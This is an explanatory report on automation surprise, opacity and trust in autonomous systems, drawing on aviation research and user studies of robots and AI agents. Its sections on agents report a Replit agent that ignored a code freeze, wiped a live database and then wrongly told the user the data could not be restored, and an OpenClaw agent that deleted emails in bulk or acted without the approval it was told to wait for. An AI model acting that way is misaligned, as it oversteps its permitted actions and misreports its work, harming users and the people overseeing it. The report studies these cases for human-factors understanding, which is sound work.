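# Why opaque autonomous decisions surprise users and cost trust, and how testing can help

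## What is an opaque autonomous decision, and when does it surprise a user?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in situations nobody scripted in advance. Examples include driverless cars and AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that act through software tools such as email, files or a web browser. A decision by such a system is opaque when its user cannot see or work out the reasons for it at the time they matter. Some opaque decisions surprise users, who may then switch off a system that was working properly or learn too late that it wasn't working properly. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from aviation, where pilots encountered it decades ago in computerised cockpits. In this report, "user" is the broader term and includes people with no training, while "operator" means a person who directs or supervises the system.

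### Automation and autonomy

Automation, in the narrow sense, gives a fixed response to a given condition. A 2018 paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body that works for the US government, uses anti-lock brakes as the example. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues describe a controller that compares the reading of one simple sensor with a threshold and pumps the brakes accordingly. A driver can learn all of that behaviour in a sentence. The systems that the paper places at the far end of the scale take in many kinds of data at once, maintain an internal model of the world, develop several courses of action and select one.

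They divide this process into perception, reasoning and selection, and the system makes choices at every step. Before a car's software chooses to brake, it has decided whether a patch of sensor data is an object, and what kind. An onlooker sees only the resulting action. Teslas in a semi-autonomous mode twice ran into stationary fire engines at 60 mph, and nobody could tell from the behaviour alone whether a sensor, a software defect or a deliberate design choice was to blame.

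A machine can be autonomous without using machine learning. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as delegating a task to a machine, and artificial intelligence as one way to carry out the task. Its sample driverless vehicle uses machine learning to interpret camera images but might plan its route with complex hand-written rules. The degree of autonomy can also change within one trip. The vehicle drives itself on clear roads, but when it detects a road crew, it pulls over and signals for a remote human operator. The guidebook covers only military systems that act physically, so it excludes an AI agent that sorts a mailbox, though the agent chooses its actions in the same sense.

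Airliner autopilots are an intermediate case. They follow written rules, but they can change their own mode (the setting that determines which target the autopilot aims for, such as a speed or an altitude) based on sensor readings and their internal logic. Older research calls all of these systems "automation". *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) uses the word for any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, so its conclusions apply to much more than anti-lock brakes.

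### Where opacity comes from

Some decisions are opaque because a learned model produced them. In machine learning, a program adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs fit its training examples, and no engineer writes down the resulting rule. Sparrow and colleagues consider it generally impossible to follow such software line by line. The developer may therefore understand a decision little better than the user does. Sparrow and colleagues do think testers could in principle diagnose these decisions with the help of cognitive instrumentation, the defence testers' term for recording a system's internal perceptions, inferences and choices.

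In other cases the makers understand the software well, but the user can't see what state it is in. *Implications for interface design when software and hardware disagree*, an article in the engineering magazine New Electronics, describes a case that lasted less than 20 seconds. A crew had broken off a landing and climbed to about 2,000 feet when air traffic control told them to continue to 5,000. The pilot set the autopilot for that height but changed some other settings as the aircraft climbed, and one of those changes switched the autopilot to climbing at a constant speed. A light came on to show that the aircraft was approaching the target altitude, and it stayed on as the aircraft flew past. "Five thousand ... oops … it didn't arm," the captain remarked. The altitude alarms went off near 5,500 feet.

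Users can also be unaware of a rule because the designers never told them about it. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports that airline training managers said they taught pilots a certain number of "basic modes" and left them to learn the rest "on the line", that is, in ordinary service. The other modes are opaque to pilots who have not yet encountered them, even if an engineer at the manufacturer could quickly explain how they behave.

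Whether a decision is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it and when. An engineer may understand a decision that the operator cannot. A decision that is opaque to the operator during a flight may become clear a month later, after an investigator has read the logs, but that is too late for anyone who had to act on it.

### Surprise and the missing action

People's mental model of a system is their beliefs about what it will do and when. Surprise is a mismatch between those beliefs and what the system does or fails to do. It differs from startle, which Landman (2017) describes as a more physiological reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. An aircraft's slow drift off course can surprise a pilot without startling them, and a loud alarm can startle them even when they expect it.

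Aviation researchers use the term "automation surprise" for a surprise caused by automated equipment. Woods and Sarter credit the term to *Automation surprises*, a handbook chapter by Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997). To illustrate it, Woods and Sarter extend Earl Wiener's 1989 list of questions that pilots ask, such as "What is it doing now?"

Their definition includes actions that the equipment fails to take. An aircraft may stay level past the point where its descent should begin, or climb through the altitude where it should level off. These omissions are hard to catch because the crew has no action to notice. The mismatch may have begun minutes earlier, with a wrong entry or a change of mode, but crews generally discover it from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, and by then they may have little time to recover. Similarly, an office worker who expects an AI agent to send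 a reminder may find out days later that it never did.

Woods and Sarter place the greatest potential for surprise where a system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps and the system gives weak feedback. Acting without an immediate instruction is close to what autonomy means, so an autonomous system meets one of these conditions from the start. (The pilot studies behind the finding belong to the question of why users fail to predict such systems.)

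Opacity and surprise often occur together, but either can occur alone. Few drivers are surprised when a car stops itself at a stop sign, even though most couldn't explain how its software recognises the sign. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a survey of airline pilots in the Netherlands, includes one pilot's report that entering a new approach into the flight computer while already flying an approach can make the aircraft turn back towards the point where the approach begins. The pilot knew exactly why this happens but was still surprised for "a fraction of a second". To avoid surprise, a user needs enough knowledge to form the right expectation beforehand, because an explanation that comes to mind afterwards does not undo the surprise.

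### Four cases

Whether a user expected an action is separate from whether the action was right. An action is better judged by whether it served the user's task in the actual conditions than by whether the system followed its design. Designers confronted with a breakdown between crew and equipment often told Woods and Sarter that the system had "performed as designed". The autopilot that climbed through 5,000 feet did follow its settings, but it was wrong because the climb did not serve the user's task.

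| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | The Department of Defense's sample vehicle pulls over for a road crew, as its remote operator knew it would. | A cockpit function misbehaves in a way that a note to pilots ("be careful, it can burn you") had warned of, in the manner Woods and Sarter describe. |
| **Unexpected** | A delivery robot takes the long route because something blocks the short one, and its operator does not know the reason. | The autopilot in the New Electronics case flies through the altitude its crew had selected. |

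When a robot takes a wrong action that the user expected, the user isn't surprised and can plan around it, though the fault remains. Testers can easily overlook a right action that the user didn't expect, because it looks harmless and a test that records only success or failure counts it as a success. But the operator may override a sound decision or trust the robot less on the next trip, an effect that experiments on trust loss examine.

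### Surprise in bits

Information theory measures surprise in bits. If a person gave an event the probability *p*, the event carries −log₂(*p*) bits of surprise when it happens. An event the person thought certain carries none, one given an even chance carries 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

In an example with invented numbers, an operator gives a delivery robot a 5% chance of taking the long route. The robot takes it, and the surprise is −log₂(0.05) = 4.3 bits. If a colleague had told the operator beforehand that the robot takes the long route when something blocks the short one, and the operator could see a pallet in the way, the operator might have given the long route an 80% chance. The surprise from the same action would then be −log₂(0.80) = 0.3 bits.

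The same calculation applies when an expected action doesn't happen. The informed operator sees a 20% chance that the robot will take the blocked route anyway, so if it does, the surprise is 2.3 bits. The uninformed operator gave that short route a 95% chance, so the surprise would be less than 0.1 bits and the operator would not notice the mistake at first. A better mental model therefore makes sound actions less surprising and some errors more surprising, so minimising surprise alone is the wrong goal for a tester.

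Knowing the rule helps only a little if the operator can't see the situation. An operator who knows about detours but can't see the corridor, and thinks something blocks it on one trip in ten, would put the chance of a detour at roughly 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, ignoring detours for other reasons. The surprise is then 3.6 bits, not much below the original 4.3. In research on cockpits, Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* names inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the state of the automation as the two main causes of surprise, and holds that no single remedy can deal with both.

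Measuring surprise in bits has limits. Users seldom have exact probabilities in mind, and the measure doesn't reflect the stakes, so a robot that plays an unlikely tune could score the same as one that runs over somebody's foot.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when something is at stake. It matters most when decisions are opaque because, as Lee and See argue, trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully. Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves that reliance. The Department of Defense makes the same distinction, treating trust as a human feature that varies from person to person and trustworthiness as a property of the system that testers can measure more objectively.

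Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, gives three conditions for trustworthiness. When used correctly, the system must dependably do its job well and dependably avoid doing undesirable things. The people meant to work with it must also dependably use it correctly. Engineers are most likely to forget this last condition. Tate's example is a car that drives itself for hours and then needs its bored occupant to take sudden, decisive action. However well it drives, such a car cannot be trustworthy, because people are bad at monitoring a task in which they have no other part. By the same reasoning, a system is not trustworthy if its good decisions baffle operators so much that they keep switching it off.

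Calibrated trust is trust that matches a system's trustworthiness in each situation, not just on average. If a robot completes 98% of its trips by day and 60% by night, with equal numbers of each, its average is 79%. An operator who expects 79% at all hours will trust the robot less than it deserves by day (under-trust) and more than it deserves by night (over-trust). To avoid both, the operator has to know the system's operating envelope, the set of conditions in which it has been shown to work as intended. Testers can supply that knowledge before fielding (putting the system into real use, which AI companies call deployment) through characterisation, which maps what a system does across conditions and why, whereas a pass-or-fail test gives only a verdict.

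Trusting an autonomous system too much can be fatal. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, recounts the death of a Tesla driver who had posted a video of the car's Autopilot saving him from a possible collision with a truck. A few weeks later, Autopilot did not brake for a white trailer, apparently because it failed to distinguish the trailer from the bright sky behind it. The driver, who habitually took his hands off the wheel against Tesla's advice, did not brake either. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes a related tendency, automation bias, as favouring a system's output even when other information contradicts it.

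The harm from under-trust is less visible. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes drivers who keep control even though the automation could drive more safely and efficiently. The paper calls this distrust, but the word is more useful for the expectation that a system will let its user down, whether or not that expectation is warranted. A driver who expects a camera to miss white trailers against a bright sky distrusts it with good reason. Lee and See call the resulting behaviours misuse, when people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse, when they reject what it can do.

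This is why the aim is calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible. More trust would help a driver who never lets the car steer, but it would endanger one who never watches the road. Trust can also rise with no change in the system. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, Tate notes, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. That might well reassure passengers, but it was no use to regulators. Before an authority permits a system's use, it needs an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is fit for a stated use. For the operator, Tate's goal is appropriate reliance, which depends on training, interface design and familiarity as well as on test results.

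## Why do users fail to predict autonomous systems?

To rely on a system appropriately, an operator has to predict at least roughly what it will do. Researchers have studied prediction failures longest in airline cockpits. Pilots have thousands of hours of practice and their automation follows written rules, yet they often predict its behavior wrongly. Some of the reasons also apply to language models and AI agents, which have no written rules that a user could learn.

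### Modes that change without a command

A flight management system is the set of cockpit computers that steers an airliner along its route and controls its climbs and descents. It has many modes. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) count at least five for changing altitude. The same input can have different effects in different modes, so a pilot who has lost track of the current mode may give a command that would have been right in another. This problem is known as mode confusion.

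The mode can also change without anyone touching a control. Suppose a pilot of a Boeing 737-300 selects Vertical Speed mode and a steep rate of climb. The system holds that rate until the airspeed falls out of its target range. It then switches itself to Level Change mode to keep the airspeed safe, and the rate of climb may change dramatically. Woods and Sarter call this an indirect mode change. It surprises a pilot who still expects the selected rate.

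Sarter and Woods asked 887 pilots at one airline to describe their surprises with the 737-300, and 135 replied. In 28 reports, the surprise was a mode change that the pilot had not commanded. Another 38 concerned the logic of vertical navigation, in which the computer works out its own path of descent. Many of these pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated. Because so few pilots replied, the survey is better evidence of the kinds of surprise that occur than of how common they are.

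Mode confusion has contributed to at least one fatal crash. In Sarter and Woods's account, the pilot of an Airbus A320 approaching Bangalore selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of his previous target altitude. Because the aircraft was so close to that target, the selection also put it into Open Descent, a mode that sets the engines to idle and ignores altitude limits programmed earlier. The crew realised what had happened 10 seconds before impact. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close he was to the previous target.

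Sarter and Woods later collected accounts of surprises from other A320 pilots and asked how the pilots monitored the automation. Earlier studies had covered only cockpits with similar design philosophies, whereas the A320's automation had more autonomy and authority. Sarter and Woods thought surprises resulted from a mismatch between people and machines, so they expected a different design to change the number and nature of the surprises.

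### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Surveys depend on what pilots notice and remember, so Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots each fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had considerable experience flying the 737-300 for an airline, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played both the co-pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built the flight around situations that had caused trouble in their earlier work and asked questions during quiet moments.

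Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing a route or entering a holding pattern. But just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttle levers towards takeoff thrust. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again. Sixteen pilots described a procedure that did not include disconnecting it. The other four gave the right answer at once, though one of them thought disconnecting it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

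Some of the pilots who left out this step knew the relevant facts. In the debriefing, 15% of the participants could describe what the autothrottle does during takeoff, but they had not used this knowledge to answer the question. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but doesn't use when it is needed.

Pilots also had trouble during the approach to landing. Only three could name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode, which a crew might need to do quickly to avoid another aircraft. When the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display where the indicator had disappeared.

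The experiment shows how pilots can hold wrong beliefs through years of normal flying. They tend to use a few familiar methods and rarely meet situations that would expose a mistake. One participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this." The numbers don't measure how often pilots fail in service, because the researchers chose situations that would expose gaps. The pilots also only described the abandoned takeoff, and two said they would have held the levers back by hand.

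### Surprises in ordinary service

Automation surprises are fairly common in airline service, but few are serious. *Automation surprise*, a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots by De Boer and Hurts, estimated that each pilot experiences about three a year. The aircraft entered an undesired state in fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed. They estimated that each pilot experiences an event serious enough to report once every one to three years.

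The causes are less certain. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, which analyses the same survey, De Boer and Dekker report that pilots named a system malfunction as a cause in 63% of their most recent surprises. They interpret these answers as misunderstandings, since aviation systems are highly reliable. This is plausible, but they did not check it against individual flight records. They also play down excessive trust, which made up 12% of the 315 causes that pilots named. However, pilots named it in 38 of the 180 surprises, or about one in five, so some may have been surprised because they were not watching closely enough.

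Pilots with less flying experience and those on duty for more than eight hours reported more surprises. Experience therefore seems to help, but it may not give pilots a better understanding of the system. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which properly functioning automation did something unexpected, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable. Each pilot saw three of five events, and the table gives the share of pilots whose explanations of an event were all acceptable.

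| What happened | Why | Pilots who explained it |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft flew through the radio beam that leads to the runway. | It approached too fast, too close or at too sharp an angle to turn in time. | 83.1% |
| The aircraft kept climbing after the pilot entered a lower altitude. | The autopilot had begun to capture the earlier altitude and did not respond to the new one. | 49.4% |
| The aircraft did not turn after takeoff. | The autopilot does not accept a turn below a certain height. | 48.3% |
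| The aircraft did not join the approach to a new runway. | The change left a gap in the stored route, so the computer held the last heading. | 29.2% |
| The aircraft missed a required altitude during a programmed descent. | The result depended on calculations that the pilot could not see. | 21.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but these figures match the numbers of pilots in its table and not the percentages.)

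Pilots did best on the event that most resembled flying by hand. A pilot flying manually who approaches the radio beam too fast will also overshoot it, so the pilots could work out the answer by imagining themselves at the controls. The events in the middle of the table have no equivalent in manual flight, and the last two depend on data stored in the computer. Mauro and colleagues found no relation between performance and flight experience, although the captains had flown an average of 9,435 hours in automated aircraft and the first officers 2,080. Experience may prevent some surprises by teaching pilots what usually happens, without teaching them why it happens.

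### What training can repair

Mauro and colleagues conclude that current training does not reliably give pilots a deep understanding of automation. They want pilots to learn, for every mode, what the system controls, which data it uses, what its targets are and what it will do if it reaches or misses them. A pilot who had learned Vertical Speed mode this way would know that an excessive climb makes the system switch to Level Change.

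Pilots can know a fact but fail to use it when they need it, a problem called inert knowledge, so teaching them more facts may not be enough. Sarter and Woods recommend that pilots practice using what they know, particularly in rare situations and those that involve moving between modes. They also want this training to continue after pilots enter service, so that experienced pilots can discover their own errors safely.

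Training managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that took more time to learn than airlines had for training. When training methods improve, commercial pressure leads airlines to shorten training rather than raise its standard.

Training also can't make up for a display on which a mode change is easy to miss. De Boer and Hurts attribute surprises more to complex systems and interfaces than to errors in pilots' thinking. Mauro and colleagues agree that interfaces could improve but doubt that anyone can greatly simplify the automation itself, because it has to operate in a complex environment. None of these studies compared pilots with and without deeper training, so the number of surprises it would prevent is unknown.

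### Guessing a model's abilities from one answer

Training of this kind depends on somebody being able to write down the rules. Nobody can list in advance which questions a language model will answer correctly, so users have to generalise from the answers they have seen.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) compares how people predict a language model's abilities with how they judge one another's expertise. Someone who can answer college physics questions can presumably do elementary arithmetic, but we can't infer from this whether they know Japanese literature. Such inferences are often sound for people, but a language model's abilities need not go together in the same way.

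To measure how people generalise from a model's answers, researchers asked online participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They gathered 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed enough of a pattern that a small language model trained on the examples could rank a pair that changed people's beliefs above one that did not about 81% of the time. It also predicted that wrong answers would change beliefs more often than right ones (46% against 32%).

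People's inferences failed when a model's combination of right and wrong answers would seem odd in a human. Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also tracked the positions of players who swapped places in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem. Participants who saw the correct answer raised their estimate of the model's chance of getting the other question right.

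A more capable model can therefore perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. They imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. A user who understands the weaker model gives it only the arithmetic and gets 100% correct answers. The same user sees the stronger model succeed at advanced calculus, gives it all 300 questions and gets 67%. The stronger model has still produced twice as many correct answers, so whether the user is worse off depends on the cost of the 100 errors.

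Vafa and colleagues accounted for how much errors matter to the user when they compared eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best for a user who would rely on a model whenever its chance of success seemed above 50%, but it came last for a user who demanded 99%. Scores at the 99% threshold differed little, ranging from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers used predicted beliefs instead of live participants. All eight models are now old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The calculus example doesn't depend on the ranking and applies to any model with uneven abilities.

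### Beliefs that carry over

Real users see many answers, which should give them a chance to correct a bad first guess. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how well they do this. In the study, 240 people worked with a simulated AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The system gave scripted outputs with a fixed accuracy for each task. Participants estimated this accuracy as they went and chose whether to accept the system's output or do the work themselves.

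Participants carried their beliefs from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher a person's estimate was at the end of a task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. A user who finished grammar checking with an estimate of 90% would begin travel planning 9 to 12 points more optimistic than one who finished at 60%.

Biswas and colleagues say that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict for real systems, since good grammar may be some evidence of general quality. In this experiment, however, the researchers set the accuracy for each task separately, so a participant's experience with grammar was a poor guide to the travel plans.

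Participants were also slow to correct themselves. They changed their estimates in the right direction but at only about half the rate that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, would require. If the evidence justified a fall from 80% to 70%, for example, a typical participant would stop near 75%. Their decisions to accept the system's output followed mainly from these beliefs. (The paper's abstract and introduction disagree on whether confidence in one's own ability made a further difference.)

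### Agents without a list of modes

A wrong answer about travel does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an AI agent can act on its own output. Its actions are also much harder to foresee than an autopilot's. A pilot could in principle study every mode in the manual, whereas an agent that can run commands on a computer can do almost anything the computer allows. To predict what it will do, the user usually has only an instruction in ordinary language and some memory of how the agent behaved before.

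Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, described one such case on X in July 2025. He was building an application with the agent of Replit, an online programming service. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, and he expected this "code freeze" to hold. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which contained records on more than 1,200 executives. It then reported that he could not restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

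Lemkin's freeze instruction existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent still had access to change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. The agent also produced an explanation, that it had panicked, but a language model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it reflects what caused the action.

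In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how she had nearly lost her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked well on a less important inbox, so she expected the same on her main one. Instead, the agent began deleting emails in bulk. She could not stop it by messaging from her phone and had to run to the computer.

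According to Yue, the main inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary to save space. The summary left out her instruction to wait. Her trial on the smaller inbox could not have revealed the problem because that inbox didn't contain enough text to trigger compaction. The system changed its behaviour because of an internal condition, without a command from the user, as the 737 did when it switched from Vertical Speed to Level Change.

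## Why does an unexpected action reduce trust, even when it succeeds?

When OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails against her instructions, she had good reason to trust it less. But trust can also fall after an unexpected action that was sound. In experiments, people rated a robot lower when it left its planned path, even when the new path turned out to be better. Explanations and good results both reduced this drop, but neither always eliminated it.

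### From a failed prediction to a loss of trust

Users lose trust in steps. When the system does something they did not predict, they look for a cause. If nothing in the surroundings seems to explain the action, they tend to blame the system, and they may then expect less of it in other situations too.

In *Explanations and trust*, Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023) showed 148 people online videos of a search-and-rescue robot that first followed its planned search path and later left it. After each search, the robot and its human partner held a debriefing. Once the robot had left the path, participants trusted it less and assigned more of the responsibility to the robot and less to the human. The study compared four explanation conditions in the second debriefing. Trust fell least when the explanation gave the reason for the change and cited what the robot had sensed around it. Participants only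 watched the videos, so they had nothing at stake.

Without an explanation, people attribute the same behaviour to different causes. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes interviews with people who had worked alongside two robots while the researchers interrupted communications. Some thought the robots were being rude or selfish, some thought they had more important work to do, and others thought there was "some kind of signal problem". Each belief leads to a different prediction. A user who suspects a weak signal will expect trouble only where reception is poor, but one who thinks the robot is selfish may expect it anywhere.

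A robot's manner can also affect how people explain its errors. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* describes an experiment in which 50 people talked and made decisions with a humanoid robot. They saw an emotionless robot's errors as mechanical, but saw the same errors by an expressive robot as breaches of social norms.

This loss of trust spreads to other situations to varying degrees. Biswas and colleagues found that people carried part of their estimate of an AI system's accuracy from one task to the next. But among students who used OpenClaw for several tasks, trust fell sharply after one task and returned to its earlier level on the next.

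### A better route that nobody announced

Researchers have to vary the surprise and the result separately to learn how much each matters. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Journey or the Destination*, with 82 people, mostly students, in a virtual military mission. A four-legged robot led each participant to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. On the training run, the robot crossed a river by a bridge. On the actual mission, the river had dried up, and the robot turned off towards the riverbed before the participant could see it.

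The robot told half the participants that it had found a faster route because the river was dry, but said nothing to the other half when it turned. Some participants in each group then learned that they had arrived two minutes early, and the rest learned that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed.

Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a 7-point scale. Just after the turn, before anyone knew whether the new route was a good one, ratings held steady for the robot that gave its reason, and the silent robot scored 1.2 points lower.

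The mission's outcome affected the final ratings more than the explanation did. Success and failure were 1.6 points apart, while the explained and silent turns were 0.8 apart. Trust in the silent robot recovered significantly when the mission succeeded, but its ratings still did not differ significantly from those of a robot that had explained its route and then failed. Failure reduced trust about as much with an explanation as without one, although Kox and colleagues had expected an explanation to soften the effect.

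The measured effect of the outcome may be somewhat too large. Participants who would later hear that the robot succeeded already thought it more benevolent than other participants did before it left its path, and the outcome can't have caused that earlier difference.

Besides surprising participants, the silent turn broke the agreed plan. The researchers had told participants that it was crucial to follow the plan strictly because it had been coordinated with the helicopter pilot. A participant could reasonably have objected to the turn even if they could have guessed the reason for it. The experiment therefore combines a failed prediction with a possible breach of the user's wishes. The robot's voice might also have affected trust, since only the robot that explained its actions spoke. Kox and colleagues doubt that the voice alone made the difference, because spoken updates had no effect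 on trust in the training run, when everything went to plan.

### Doubts about ability and about respect for the user's wishes

A user who sees a robot leave its path may doubt that it can find the way or that it will keep to the agreed plan. Researchers commonly divide perceived trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence is the belief that a partner's priorities match one's own interests, and integrity is the belief that it keeps to acceptable principles. These ideas can apply to a robot without feelings because its developers set its priorities, and a user can judge whether those priorities are acceptable.

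In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) compared two explanations for the same mishap. A virtual partner led each of 44 students through an area with hidden explosives, and one went off a few metres ahead of them without doing harm. In one mission, the partner said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger because they were losing time. Each student heard both explanations, one per mission, and rated the partner from 1 to 5.

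| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Error** (weak sensor) | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Choice** (quickest route) | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Ratings of the partner's ability partly recovered whether it admitted an error or described a deliberate choice. After it admitted an error, ratings of its benevolence and integrity also returned almost to where they had started. After it described a deliberate choice, integrity ratings barely changed and benevolence ratings fell further. The students had learned that their partner would put the mission ahead of their safety. An accurate explanation can therefore lower trust, and it should when it reveals a priority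 that the user doesn't share.

The students' trust in the partner's ability rose after it admitted that its sensor was inadequate, which Kox and colleagues had not expected. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor and excused the partner. Separating the two makes sense for a soldier carrying a detector, but a robot's sensor is part of the robot, and the next hidden explosive would be just as hard for it to detect. Because every partner gave some explanation, part of the recovery in trust may have come with time, but time can't account for the difference between the two explanations' effects.

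Trust was also lower in the second mission, whichever explanation came first. Lyons and colleagues always showed their robot's deviation in the second video, so the order may explain part of the drop in trust they recorded.

Half the students had a human partner and half had a robot, and the pattern was the same for both. *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context*, however, reports that failures of ability worsened people's mood more when a robot committed them, while breaches of integrity or benevolence did so more when a human committed them. Kox and colleagues suggest that they may have missed such a difference because both partners in their study were virtual characters with little scope for interaction.

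*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (Jelínek and Fischer, 2023) reports a smaller experiment in which people played a guessing game with a small humanoid robot as their teammate. The robot then became mean or started playing against them. Moral trust fell significantly, but trust in the robot's performance did not. Only 14 people remained in the analysis, and the performance result was close to significance (p = 0.07), so the experiment doesn't show that performance trust is unaffected.

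### Delegation regret

An AI agent can raise the same doubt about the user's wishes even when it does its job well. For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw. The students knew chatbots well but had never used a comparable agent. They worked with invented documents and a test email account, and rated each task from 1 to 5.

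| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this in their written comments, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts that the agent acted competently but regrets that it acted without approval. They distinguish it from a loss of trust after bad output and from automation surprise, which they treat as confusion about what a system did or why.

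The students had, however, asked the agent to send the email. One acknowledged this but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review, because the student might have wanted to add or leave out something. These students expected the agent to pause and it didn't, so their regret does involve surprise. It also shows that a user who tells an agent to send an email may not have approved the final text.

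The schedule task is a clearer case of an action that nobody requested. OpenClaw planned the two days but also saved a file in the student's folder without mentioning it, which surprised 8 of the 20 students. One complained that the agent "failed to mention" the file. Average trust for this task was still 3.85, close to the scores for the other tasks except the email task. An unannounced action that is harmless and easy to undo may surprise many people without reducing their trust much.

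Pochampally and colleagues suggest that trust fell because the email was irreversible and visible to somebody else, and that high stakes alone were not enough to lower it. The comparison behind this is weak. The submission check had the highest stakes, but the agent only identified a file without submitting it, so the student kept control. The researchers acknowledge that the email task differed from this check in several ways. The email task also had the lowest success rating of the five, so a worse result may explain some of the lower trust.

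The study's sample was also small, all the students did the tasks in the same order, and the researchers tested only one version of one agent, which happened to send emails without a preview. They also asked the students to name the most confusing or risky aspect of each task, which invites complaints. The study is good evidence that people can object to a competent action, but it doesn't show how common delegation regret is or how strongly it affects later use.

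The students didn't reject the agent as a whole. Compared with ordinary chatbots, 14 of 20 thought it more capable and 18 thought it riskier. None ruled out using it, though nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks. (Previews and approval requests are possible remedies, which belong with the question of what a system should tell its operator while it works.)

### Explanations, apologies and denials

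The robot that announced its dry-river route kept its users' trust throughout the detour. An explanation may help less when a robot refuses a direct request. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire because it was helping somebody leave the building, out of the player's sight. Half the players received only the message "I'm busy." The other half learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. In both cases, the robot came back after 30 seconds.

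The players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at fixed points in the game.

| | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"I'm busy"** | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| **Reason given** | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The refusal was justified, but trust fell steeply in both groups. The reason for the refusal made little difference at first but a large difference by the end. Trust probably fell at first because, whatever the reason, the player still had a fire to put out and nobody to help. Webb and colleagues similarly suggest that people first react emotionally to the refusal and then judge it more carefully.

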